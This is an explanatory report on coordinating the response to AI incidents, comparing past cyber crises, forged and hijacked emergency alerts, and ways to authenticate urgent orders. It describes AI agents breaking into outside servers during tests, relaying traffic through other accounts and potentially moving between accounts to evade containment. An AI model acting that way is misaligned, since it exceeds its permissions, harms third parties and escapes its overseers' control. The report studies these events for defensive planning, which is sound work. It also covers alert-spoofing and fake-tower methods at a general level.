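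The responders could not trust their own email because the intruders had been reading mail at several agencies. CISA warned that the intruders were targeting the accounts of security staff, and advised victims to plan their response out-of-band, meaning over a system separate from the compromised one. Senior Homeland Security officials reportedly switched to freshly wiped phones and the messaging app Signal. This worked because they already knew one another. A duty officer could not use Signal to reach a cloud operator whose number she didn't have.

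The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed the response in January 2022. Officials told the auditors that a central forum with private companies had helped. They also said sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and that evidence was patchy because agencies had kept different logs for different lengths of time. The government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April 2021, four months after the discovery.

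When a severe flaw was found in Log4j, it was hard to know whom to warn because nobody had a list of the products that contained it. Log4j is a free component that records events inside a vast number of Java programs. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Log4j's volunteer maintainers on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December, before most users could install a fix. CISA opened a public catalogue of affected products, and companies and volunteers added what they found. It also brought large technology firms together through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with industry.

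The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reviewed the Log4j vulnerability in 2022. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, and the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. An incident with an openly released AI model would resemble Log4j more than SolarWinds, because nobody keeps a list of who runs a copy. There might also be no comparable inquiry afterwards, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

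All three responses lasted weeks or months. The SolarWinds order took less than a day and was the only step in them that would have been quick enough for the agents at Hugging Face. CISA could issue it because it already had authority over the agencies concerned and a list of them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion before Congress

On 2 December 2026, two House subcommittees discussed the summer's AI intrusions at the House Oversight Committee's hearing *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told members that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Chilson wanted regulators to use existing laws. Morgan Plummer of Americans for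 Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make companies report serious incidents to federal regulators. *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), by cybersecurity policy specialist Nick Leiserson, uses three recent cyber incidents and an outage to argue that Congress must strengthen the country's institutions.

The July response was less coordinated than the response to Conficker. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and notified the owners of other affected services directly. Neither company's first public statement mentions a government agency bringing them together.

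Two of those other services are the closest real counterparts to the cloud providers in the invented case. OpenAI's models had used an account on one to relay traffic and an account on the other to store data. If the owners had known this during the intrusion, they could have cut off part of the infrastructure the agents were using.

Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from AI models, a problem that earlier responders did not have. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and did in hours work that would usually take days. OpenAI later gave the company access to its programme for vetted defenders. This kind of vetting, like the contact lists, is best arranged before an incident.

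### CISA's exercise

CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They looked for opportunities to share information, worked on procedures for contact between companies and government, and assessed their own response plans.

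CISA put the lessons into a playbook instead of publishing a critique of the participants' performance. It tested a draft with about 150 people at a second exercise in San Francisco that September and released the playbook in January 2025. The playbook is mostly checklists of what a company should include when it voluntarily reports an AI-related incident or vulnerability to CISA. A shared format like this is useful at night, when the person who answers may know nothing about AI and needs to ask the right questions in the right order.

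The exercise left out the hardest parts of the invented case. Participants were all awake, in the same room and already introduced, so nobody had to find the right person or prove their identity. The exercise also dealt with incidents that endanger an AI system, or other systems it enables, and disrupt how the system behaves. An agent that works normally while breaking into somebody else's servers doesn't fit that description well. This focus was reasonable in 2024, because most experts then expected AI systems to be the targets of attacks. A new exercise should begin with a developer's own agent as the intruder and a phone call that nobody answers.

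### Where the comparison fails

Prior contact between people is the least technical part of cyber response and the easiest to apply to AI incidents. ICANN's introductions, FIRST's directory and the Signal groups of December 2020 all depended on people having dealt with each other before the emergency. AI developers can build such contact with little effort by exchanging names and phone numbers with the large cloud providers and calling them occasionally. They can also use the labels and report formats from cyber response.

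Patching applies only partly to AI incidents. When a program has a flaw, its maker issues a fix and users install it. OpenAI could handle one part of the July incident this way, because its models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw that it could report to the vendor. But no patch exists for a model's tendency to break rules when a task is hard. Retraining takes time and may not work, so the quick measures are to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and close its accounts. The emergency message therefore has to go first to whoever can do those things, and a general notice to all users comes later.

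Cyber responders can also act before they know who is responsible. The agencies could remove the SolarWinds program without knowing which country had tampered with it. Identifying an AI agent's developer may be the fastest way to end an incident, because the developer may be able to switch the agent off. The developer is also easier to identify than a cyber attacker, since its logs may show that the agent is its own. Finding out only requires asking every likely developer at the same time, but no existing body has that job.

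Threat response also faces a legal difficulty. The main US law against hacking requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and Johnson points out that in many of this year's cases no human had asked the agent to break in. The FBI may therefore identify a victim and the server responsible but have no crime to investigate. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed changing the law to make developers criminally liable. That would give investigators a clearer role, but it would also give a duty officer a strong reason to call a lawyer before calling CISA.

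The assumption that fails most seriously is that a compromised system stays passive while responders work on it. Human attackers adapt too, but Conficker's creators needed weeks to change their worm after they saw the defenders' method. An agent might move to new accounts before the providers have closed the old ones. Even when people direct the attack, AI shortens the time between the first break-in and serious damage, according to December 2025 testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. A Unified Coordination Group that convenes after two days would be far too late to contain an agent that moves this quickly, although it could still manage the aftermath.

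### One centre or two?

Supporters of extending the cyber bodies to cover AI incidents can point out that CISA already has a 24-hour operations centre for taking reports, relationships with the cloud companies, and counterparts in dozens of countries. Nearly all the serious AI incidents of 2026 involved agents getting into computers, which is CISA's field. In the first hour nobody knows whether the intruder is a person or an agent, so a separate number for AI incidents would force callers to guess which to use. A new centre would also spend years building the contacts it needed, and its staff would get little practice if it received few calls.

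The main arguments for a separate AI centre are its staff's knowledge and the range of incidents it could handle. Its staff would know how to read an agent's transcript, what a given model can do and whom to call at each developer in an emergency. They could ask all the developers at once whether an agent is theirs. They could also take calls about incidents that are not cyber incidents, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. CISA's draft leaves the physical consequences of such an incident to other plans. A developer might also speak more freely to specialists than to an agency that works alongside the FBI. CISA's staff losses strengthen the case, because an overstretched agency may treat AI calls as secondary to its main work.

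On balance, callers should have one number, CISA's, with an on-call desk of AI specialists to support it. The specialists could come from NIST, perhaps, which already works with the developers on testing. This arrangement keeps the existing contacts, and callers don't have to decide which agency to call. It would fail if Congress added the duty without providing the staff, since an unstaffed desk is worse than none. The subject will come up again on 10 December at *Not If, But When*, the House Homeland Security Committee's hearing on readiness for a major incident.

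### The calls after 02:10

The duty officer should call CISA's operations centre first, even though it has no AI desk. Whatever the cause, she has a cyber incident. Under federal policy, the agency that takes the first report passes it to the others, so she needn't decide whether it belongs to the FBI. She gives the account identifiers, what the monitors recorded, and a phone number outside the company's own systems.

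CISA's watch officer should then call the two cloud providers, with the developer on the line if possible. The officer can vouch for the request, and the developer can answer questions about the accounts. The officer gives both providers the same incident number and AMBER+STRICT label, and asks both to preserve the logs and freeze the accounts for an hour. At this stage it is only a request, and whether anyone could make it an order is a separate question.

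If nobody at CISA has taken charge after, say, fifteen minutes, a colleague of the duty officer should ring the providers' security desks directly and tell CISA. A large developer will probably have contacts at those desks, but the providers may never have heard of a small one, just as the registries had not heard of the Conficker group before ICANN called them.

If one of the providers is abroad, CISA can call that country's national team and ask it to phone the provider. This takes a few more minutes, but the operator is more likely to recognise the caller's voice, or at least to know where to verify the call.

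## How have emergency alerts been forged or hijacked?

Response teams can call each other back to check a message, but the millions of people who receive a public alert can't, so they depend on the equipment that brings it to their phone or television. Attackers can misuse that equipment by spoofing or hijacking alerts. A spoofed alert is forged to look as if it came from an official originator, the body entitled to send it. A hijacked alert is a false message that someone sends through the official system after breaking into it. Digital signatures can expose a spoofed alert, but a hijacked alert may carry a valid signature if the attacker has stolen an official's login.

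### The path of a US alert

The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the US communications regulator, describes how US emergency alerts reach broadcasters and phone companies. More than 2,000 federal, state, local and tribal authorities can send alerts through IPAWS, a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). An official writes the alert in software, often a private vendor's, and marks the area it covers. The software adds a digital signature, a code that shows who sent the message and that nobody has changed it. The gateway holds the public keys needed to check these signatures. It signs the alert again and sends it on.

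Broadcasters' equipment fetches the signed version of an alert from the gateway over the internet. It also monitors other stations, which relay alerts as coded tones followed by a spoken message. This relay dates from the Cold War, and the FCC has kept it because it still works when the internet fails.

| Hop | What protects the message |
|---|---|
| Originator to federal gateway | The originator's signature |
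| Gateway to broadcaster, over the internet | The gateway's signature; stations must reject an invalid one, but may air a message that has none |
| Station to station, by coded tones | No signature; the equipment acts on the codes for area, type of emergency and expiry |
| Station to radio or television | Nothing |
| Gateway to phone company and its towers | The gateway's signature, then the company's own network security |
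| Tower to phone | Nothing |

The exception for unsigned messages dates from 2018, when many state and local authorities did not yet use the gateway. For phone alerts, Sangtae Ha, a computer scientist who has tested the link between the cell tower and the user, found huge vulnerabilities there but considers the route from the government to the towers "reasonably secure", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *National emergency alerts potentially vulnerable to attack*.

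### A fake presidential alert

In January 2018, an official mistakenly sent a missile warning to people in Hawaii. That October, the US government tested the Presidential Alert, which phone users cannot switch off. *Securing the Wireless Emergency Alerts System*, by Gyuhong Lee, Sangtae Ha and colleagues at the University of Colorado, examines whether an outsider could forge such an alert and how many phones the forgery would reach. They first presented the results in 2019.

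A phone needs information from a tower's announcements to connect, so it reads them before verifying who runs the tower. Emergency alerts travel in these announcements, so a phone can display an alert from a fake tower even if it later rejects that tower. 3GPP, the body that sets mobile phone standards, chose this design so that alerts would reach as many phones as possible, including those without a working SIM card.

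The team built a fake cell tower from equipment that anyone can buy and kept it inside a shielded laboratory. All nine phone models they tested, from five manufacturers, displayed alerts without authenticating the network. To estimate an attack's reach, they measured a harmless signal in a campus building and simulated a forgery at the university's football stadium. In the simulation, four portable transmitters outside the stadium covered 49,300 of its 50,000 seats, and about 90% of the phones in those seats, or roughly 44,000, showed the alert.

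The stadium figure assumes that every phone is idle, and phones in active use are harder to reach. The attack is also local, and Help Net Security's *Emergency Presidential Alerts can be spoofed, researchers warn* points out that a forger would need quite a lot of effort to reach a small part of the population. But a false bomb warning could kill people in a packed stadium even if it reached no one outside.

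Lee and colleagues proposed two defences. The phone could look for signs of a fake tower, such as a connection that fails just before the alert arrives or a signal that doesn't match the known towers nearby, and add a warning to the alert if it finds any. Alternatively, the phone company could sign each alert, and the phone would display only those with a valid signature.

### Why the last hop is hard to sign

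A phone can check a signature only if it already has the right public key. The Colorado team suggested that phone companies send the key over their authenticated connection with each customer, or install it remotely on the SIM card. Both methods work for customers at home, but a French visitor to New York would need keys from an American company, and a phone with no SIM card would have no key. Someone also has to replace keys that expire or are stolen.

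Signatures must also fit in the alert. The team's signature and time stamp together took 68 bytes, nearly as much as the whole text of an older 90-character alert, but they fit easily in the newer 360-character format. Quantum computers may one day break today's signatures, however, and the main US standard for quantum-resistant ones needs at least 2,420 bytes, about twice the maximum size of an entire phone alert.

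Old phones and towers will stay in use for years. New phones that rejected unsigned alerts would miss genuine warnings from towers that had not been upgraded, but if they accepted unsigned alerts during the changeover, a forger could leave out the signature. Lee and colleagues warn that blocking valid alerts might be more dangerous than keeping the vulnerable system. That is a strong argument for labelling doubtful alerts instead of blocking them, at least until nearly all equipment can sign alerts.

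### 5G and the regulator

The newer 5G networks have the same weakness. Bitsikas and Pöpper (2022), in *You have been warned*, reproduced the forgery on them. Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou (2026), in *From Spoofing to Trust*, tested four phones and a tablet in a controlled environment, and all five displayed forged alerts. The team also copied a real Saudi test alert, in Arabic and English, and added a link users could tap. A forger might therefore use an alert to steal passwords rather than cause panic.

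Their defence needs no keys, because the phone listens to neighbouring towers and marks an alert as unverified if too few of them are sending it. This can expose a forger, who often has only one transmitter, since a real alert usually comes from many towers, often belonging to several companies. The defence worked in the laboratory on a simulated handset, but the researchers couldn't easily access the radio functions it needs on commercial phones. In a remote area with a single tower, the phone would mark a genuine alert as unverified. A forger with several transmitters, as in the stadium simulation, might pass the check.

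In June 2026 the FCC declined to require phone companies to guard against fake cell towers. It knew of no successful attack of this kind on US phone alerts, and it left the problem to the standards body 3GPP, which last published a study of it in 2023. Emergency managers in Washington State had asked for authentication from the originator to the phone. The FCC replied that supporters of such measures had not adequately explained why the benefits would outweigh the costs.

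People would almost certainly notice a forged alert in a full stadium, so the lack of reports is good evidence that nobody has yet sent one in the United States. It is weaker evidence that nobody will in the next few years. Criminals in several countries already use fake cell towers to send fraudulent text messages, so they have much of the equipment and experience they would need to forge an alert.

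### Hijacked broadcasts

Broadcasters have had many more real attacks. In February 2013, somebody broke into the alert equipment of several American television stations and announced that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living. The stations had left the factory passwords on equipment reachable from the internet. The false alert reached only those stations' viewers, and KRTV in Montana told its audience the same day that there was no emergency. Five months later, *Hardware powering the US Emergency Alert System can be easily tricked* (Leyden, 2013) reported that the software inside some alert equipment contained private cryptographic keys, which are no longer very secret once they come with the product.

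The same weakness was still causing problems twelve years later. On 23 November 2025 hijackers replaced a Houston sports station's commentary on an American football game with racist audio. A power cut had damaged the station's transmission equipment the day before, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025). A public radio station in Richmond, Virginia, had been hijacked days earlier. In one of the two cases the intruders played fake emergency tones before a racist song, according to Keys's *FCC urges radio stations to lock down Barix equipment after hacks* (2025).

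The intrusions affected several stations in Texas and Virginia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts*. The hijackers apparently replaced the regular programme on networked audio devices with their own stream. A station can't correct a false alert until somebody there knows about it, and a station that runs unattended at night may take a long time to find out.

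Successful attacks continued into 2026, and the FCC concluded that years of advice had failed. In a nationwide test in 2023, about 23% of the alert equipment had outdated software or no longer received regular updates. One group of small broadcasters had found 730 login screens for alert equipment open to the internet. On 31 July, the FCC (2026) published rules that require broadcasters to replace default passwords, install security updates promptly and put the equipment behind a firewall. Broadcasters had 60 days, until the end of September, to comply. The FCC estimates that the rules will take each broadcaster about ten hours a year.

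These rules make break-ins harder but do not help a station recognise a false message, so the FCC has also proposed that stations reject unsigned internet alerts. The main objection is that the equipment might reject genuine alerts too, but in the 2023 test only 23 of 20,682 participants reported a problem with the signature.

Signing the coded tones would be harder, because they carry very little data. An advisory committee calculated that a common type of signature, sent twice, would add 8.6 seconds, and the delay would probably grow with every station in the relay. Each station would also need up-to-date certificates for all the stations it listens to. It would normally fetch them over the internet, but the relay is meant to work when the internet is down. The FCC has asked for comments on this problem without proposing a solution.

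### Sirens in Dallas

Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, all 156 outdoor warning sirens in Dallas, Texas, began to sound. They went off repeatedly until about 01:20, when city staff shut the whole system down. The sirens responded to an unencrypted radio command, so nobody had to break into the city's computers. Security specialists suspected a replay, in which somebody records a genuine command and sends it again later.

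The sirens carried no message, so people could not tell what the danger was or that there was none. They made about 4,400 emergency calls that night, and some callers waited several minutes for an answer. People with real emergencies had to wait in the same queue. The city then added encryption, but an attacker can still record and replay an encrypted command unless each command contains something that changes, such as the time or a number that the siren accepts only once.

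### Two stolen logins in Brazil

The largest recent hijacking took place in Brazil on the night of 19 June 2026. The most detailed account, Sputnik Brasil's *Contas da Defesa Civil do Pará são usadas em disparos de alertas* (2026), comes from Russian state media but cites documents that the responsible Brazilian ministry sent to the federal police.

Someone used the login of a civil defence official in the northern Brazilian state of Pará to send alerts to Rio de Janeiro and Curitiba at 23:41 and 23:45. The technical team blocked the account, but more alerts went out at 01:20 through a second Pará official's account. At 01:30, almost two hours after the first alert, the authorities shut down the entire platform, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Brazil’s emergency alert system and sent ‘misanthropy’ to millions*.

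The documents list ten alerts, but The Record's *Suspected cyberattack triggers false emergency alerts across parts of Brazil* reports at least a dozen. Many contained little more than the word "misanthropy", and one warned of an alien attack. All were sent at the "extreme" level, which makes a phone sound a loud alarm even in silent mode. Bloomberg Government's *Millions in Brazil Get Fake Government Mobile Alert After Hack* (2026) reports that the alerts woke millions of people, but that the government did not disclose how many phones received them.

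Stolen passwords were probably only part of the problem. Officials in Pará should not have been able to send alerts to Rio, some 2,500 kilometres away, but the ministry's documents suggest that the platform did not restrict accounts to their own territory. It apparently identified the account at login without checking what that account was allowed to do. With a working territorial limit, the thief could have sent false alerts to only one state.

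The attack also led Brazil's civil defence authority to disable real phone alerts, according to BSS's *Brazil probes possible cyberattack on alert system* (2026), an AFP report. By Sunday the national disaster centre could send them again, but only when states asked it to. This precaution was sensible, but it added a step before any flood warning.

The FCC's new rules would not have prevented a similar attack in the United States. They cover broadcasters' equipment, but the thief in Brazil used alert originators' accounts. The American counterpart of the Brazilian platform is FEMA's gateway, which the FCC does not regulate.

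### Attacks on alert vendors

Many local governments send alerts through a private company's platform, so one intrusion can affect hundreds of them. In November 2025 a ransomware gang attacked CodeRED, which cities and counties across the United States used to warn residents, and stole contact details and passwords. The owner abandoned the damaged platform and moved customers to a new one with data from a backup more than seven months old. Some communities were without the service for weeks and used social media or door-to-door visits instead. There is no sign that the gang sent false alerts.

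In June 2026 an alert platform that serves major US cities suffered a nationwide outage. Pro-Iran hackers claimed responsibility and two days later, as a heatwave approached, said they had also hit the National Weather Service's website, according to Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026). Such groups have an interest in exaggerating, so their claim alone does not establish the cause. In both cases the immediate result was a loss of information, which the public notices much more slowly than a false alarm.

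### False alerts in wartime

Forged warnings are more credible when people are already expecting an attack. In June 2022, sirens sounded in Jerusalem and Eilat for nearly an hour, and Israeli officials suspected a cyberattack on municipal loudspeaker systems. In February 2023, radio stations in several Russian cities told listeners to take shelter from a missile strike. The Russian authorities blamed hackers and announced the same day that the warning was false. In October 2023, hackers exploited a flaw in a privately developed Israeli rocket-alert app to send some users a warning of a nuclear attack.

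During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israelis received text messages that claimed to come from the military's Home Front Command and told them to stay away from bomb shelters. These may have been the most dangerous forged alerts. While people who believed a false siren lost an hour of sleep in a shelter, anyone who believed these messages might have been in the street when a real missile arrived.

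### Forged orders and forged all-clears in an AI incident

Most hijackers so far have wanted attention, and their alerts about zombies and aliens were obviously fake. An attacker who wanted to interfere with the response to an AI incident would send something dull and plausible. In the invented case, the attacker might send the cloud provider's night operator a forged order at 02:40 to close a hospital's account. Or the attacker might write at 03:15, after the operator has frozen the right accounts, claiming that the agent was running an approved test and telling the provider to restore its access.

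The false all-clear could do more harm than no message at all. Without a message, the accounts stay frozen until somebody decides otherwise, but an operator who believes the all-clear will restore the agent's access while the responders think they have contained it. An all-clear is also easy to believe, since it lets a tired operator reopen a paying customer's account and stop worrying.

Checks should therefore be stricter when a forgery could do more harm. A short freeze is easy to reverse, so fairly light evidence is enough. Closing a data centre or reopening a suspect account should require confirmation from a second person, reached at a number the provider already had on file.

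In an AI incident channel, the equivalent of the territorial limit missing in Brazil is a limit on what each login can authorize. A duty officer's credentials might allow her to request a short freeze of named accounts, but not to shut down a region or cancel another company's request. A thief who stole them could then do only limited damage. The second Pará login is also a warning that once responders find one forged message, they should suspect every other login to the same system and recheck the orders they have already carried out.

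The developer and the operator will also need a separate channel for corrections. Brazil had to shut down the platform it could have used to tell people to ignore the false alerts. If somebody forges an all-clear in the developer's name, the developer cannot expect the operator to believe a denial sent through the same channel.

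## How can a recipient check that a warning or an order is genuine?

An impostor could copy the duty officer's voice, so the cloud provider's night operator needs to check for something that only the real developer has, such as a secret key, a sheet of codes or a telephone on a particular desk. The two companies must arrange this beforehand, because if they first exchange keys at 02:10, the operator can't tell whether the key came from the developer.

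### Signatures and shared keys

A digital signature uses two keys. The duty officer keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. Her software reduces the message to a short fingerprint and combines it with the private key to make the signature. The operator's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes one digit of an account number, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

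The operator also has to know that the public key belongs to the developer. The usual evidence is a certificate, a statement signed by an issuing authority that the operator already trusts. Stealing the authority's key is more dangerous than stealing an officer's key, because it lets the thief invent any number of officers instead of signing as just one. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuing authority, and made hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used one to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

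A message authentication code (MAC) also lets a recipient check a message, using a single secret key that both sides hold. The sender's software computes a tag, T = MAC(*k*, *m*), from the key *k* and the message *m*, and sends it with the message. The recipient computes the tag again and checks that it matches the one received. This is fast and needs no certificate. But because either side could have made the tag, it can't prove to a court that the developer wrote the request. A provider that fears a lawsuit from the frozen customer will want a signature too.

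### Codes, challenges and call-backs

One-time codes work over an ordinary telephone. Both sides hold the same numbered list, the caller reads out the next code, and both cross it off. An electronic token can replace the list. It computes codes from a stored secret and the time, typically producing a new six-digit code every 30 seconds. A blind guess has one chance in a million of being right, but repeated guesses raise the odds, so the desk should stop accepting attempts after a few failures.

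A one-time code is weak because it isn't tied to a specific request. An impostor could call the duty officer, pose as the provider, ask for a code, and then use it to close a different account.

In challenge and response, the recipient picks an unpredictable challenge and the caller has to give the matching answer. Soldiers have long done this by radio with printed tables. One soldier names a row and column, and the other reads back the entry. A recording of an earlier call is useless because the next challenge will be different. The officer should also challenge the operator, because she is about to tell a stranger which accounts she suspects.

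Calling back needs the least equipment. The operator hangs up and dials the developer's number from a list made earlier, ignoring any number the caller offers. This works only if the list is correct and the phone network connects the call to the right place. In January 2024 a criminal with a fake identity card got a phone shop to move another person's number to a new SIM card, so anyone who called that number to check a message would have reached him or his accomplices. The accomplices used the number to take over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and post false news about bitcoin funds.

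| Method | Someone steals the key or codes | Someone controls the phone network | Someone imitates a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The thief can sign as that officer until recipients stop accepting her key | The intruder can block or delay the message but can't alter it unnoticed | No effect |
| Shared-key code | The thief can pose as either side until both replace the key | As for a signature | No effect |
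| One-time code | The thief can use every code that remains | The intruder can overhear a code and use it first | The impostor needs a code, but may talk the officer into giving one |
| Challenge and response | The thief can answer any challenge | The intruder can relay genuine answers and change the request in between | The impostor needs the answer, but may get it from the officer by posing as the provider |
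| Call-back | There is no key, but a thief who edits the contact list can redirect the call | The call may reach the impostor | No effect, unless the operator accepts an incoming call as confirmation |

A signature or shared-key code is best for the request itself because it protects every word. A call-back is a good second check because it doesn't depend on the same keys.

### A request to freeze two accounts

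Suppose the duty officer wants the provider to suspend two accounts for a day. At 02:24 she sends a short structured message.

| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The developer's registered name and key numbers | Confusion about which public keys to use |
| Role | Duty officer | Overreach |
| Action | Suspend for 24 hours, delete nothing | An operator wiping the evidence |
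| Scope | Two numbered accounts at this provider | Overreach, and reuse of the message at another provider |
| Serial number | 0017 | Replay |
| Time | 02:24, with date and time zone | Replay |
| Expiry | 02:54 | Action on a request that is out of date |
| Signatures | Duty officer and head of security | Alteration and impersonation |

The signatures have to cover all the other fields. If they covered only the action, an intruder could keep the signed words "suspend for 24 hours" and change the account number to a hospital's.

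The operator's software should look up the signing key in the provider's own list, which records what each officer may ask for, rather than rely on the role stated in the message. This developer's duty officer might be allowed to freeze an account for an hour on her own signature, or for a day with a second one, and the software would refuse anything beyond that. The list should also record which accounts the developer may name without further checks. These would include the developer's own accounts, but a request about a stranger's account needs a human to look at the evidence.

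The serial number and the times together protect against replay. The software records the serial numbers it has accepted and rejects any message that arrives after its expiry. If a bad connection makes the officer send number 0017 twice, the provider acknowledges it again and does nothing more. If 0018 arrives but 0017 has not, the operator knows that a message is missing and can ask for it. Both companies' clocks must roughly agree, or a genuine request may be rejected as expired.

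The order's expiry time limits how long the provider may wait before acting, while the suspension itself has a separate length. An all-clear should name the serial number of the order it cancels, so that an old all-clear can't reopen accounts suspended under a later order. The provider should also sign its acknowledgement, because otherwise an intruder could block the order and send the officer a false confirmation.

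### Two approvals out of three

Under two-of-three approval, three officers each hold a separate key, and any two of them can authorise an action. A thief with one key can't authorise anything alone. An officer who misreads the monitors can't either, provided that the second signer looks at the evidence before approving.

If a thief has each of the three keys with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that the thief has at least two is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. When *p* is 1%, this is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400.

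Requiring two officers can also delay a valid order. By the same formula, if each officer has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, at least two of the three will answer in time in about 90% of cases. Requiring two particular people would work only 64% of the time. Even with the two-of-three rule, about one emergency in ten would still have no valid order after ten minutes. Both this calculation and the earlier one assume that the officers' failures are independent. But all three may be asleep at 02:10, and an intruder on the company's network could copy all three keys if they are stored on ordinary laptops. Each officer should keep the key on a separate hardware token, and at least one of the three should live in a different time zone.

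Extra approvals can also fail for mundane reasons. ICANN needs at least three of its trusted keyholders to attend in person before it can use the master key that protects the internet's domain names. In February 2020, a ceremony to use the key took place four days late because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill it. The delay did no harm because ICANN had scheduled the work well ahead, but a similar delay in approving an emergency order would give an AI agent more time to move between accounts.

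A reasonable compromise is for the provider to freeze the two accounts for an hour on the duty officer's signature alone, while she wakes the head of security. If no second signature arrives within the hour, a manager at the provider decides whether to keep the freeze. The accounts should not reopen automatically, because an intruder could then end the freeze by blocking the second officer's message.

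### Imitated voices and faces

The most expensive known impersonation of this kind succeeded because nobody called back to verify the request. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with convincing fakes of the officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

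That July, a Ferrari executive got messages and then a call from someone who imitated the accent of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages came from an unfamiliar number and the voice sounded slightly mechanical. The executive improvised a challenge and response by asking which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

Politicians have received similar calls. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with a man who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin ended the call after the man asked oddly loaded questions, such as whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. The State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. In spring 2025 someone impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls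 and texts to senators, governors and executives. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, some recipients became suspicious when the impostor asked questions about President Trump that Wiles would have known the answers to, or asked for money.

That June, another impostor posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Signal and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, leaving some of them voice messages. US officials called the attempts unsophisticated and unsuccessful, but did not explain what had exposed them. In Italy, callers imitating the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly a million euros, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists.

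People usually noticed the fraud because of a strange number, an odd question or a request that didn't suit the person, and rarely because the imitation was poor. A forged emergency request offers fewer such clues, because the real duty officer would also be a stranger calling at an unusual hour with an urgent demand. A personal question like the one at Ferrari is a weak check in the invented case too, because an agent that has been reading the company's mail may well know which book the chief executive recommended. The answer has to come from a code sheet or token that nobody has ever copied onto the network.

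### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The security of signatures also depends on a calculation that is hard to reverse. In the common elliptic-curve type, the private key is a number *k*, and the public key is a point Q, which the software gets by adding together *k* copies of a fixed point G (Q = *k*G). A computer can work out Q from *k* almost instantly. On P-256, a popular curve that uses 256-bit numbers, the best published way to recover *k* from Q takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far too many for any computer. Somebody who found a much shorter way could calculate the duty officer's private key from her public key and forge her signature without going near her token.

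Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of their unreleased models had led each company, independently, to mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics and not in anyone's code, a software fix won't remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier.

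They did not name the weakened algorithms or give the cost of an attack, and they are withholding their methods. According to Soghoian's understanding in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), outside experts who know more have had to promise secrecy. The secrecy is reasonable because the details might help an attacker before defenders have replaced their keys. But it means whoever runs an emergency channel can't tell whether forging a signature would cost thousands of dollars or billions.

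On 2 December, NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. Its technical guidance lists older methods to look for, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from this advice that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and explained his reasoning in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident because NSA had already recommended P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, an older method, before anyone reported an attack.

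A day later, Google gave Valsorda's reading more support by announcing in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that its Chrome browser will stop trusting issuing authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Hurst (2026) calculated in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an affected authority. Chrome will still accept 2,048-bit RSA keys from authorities, and in *What do we do with keys?* Garrett (2026) takes this as a sign that P-256 is now the weaker of the two. A browser maker is unlikely to impose so much work at such short notice without a specific reason.

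RSA's long-term safety is less clear. NSA still accepts it as a stopgap, and the computer scientist Steven Bellovin infers that the AI systems have made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem behind RSA (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). However, Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a confidential briefing, told people to assume that the warning covers RSA as well as elliptic curves (collected with other reactions in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

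### Moving an emergency channel to post-quantum signatures

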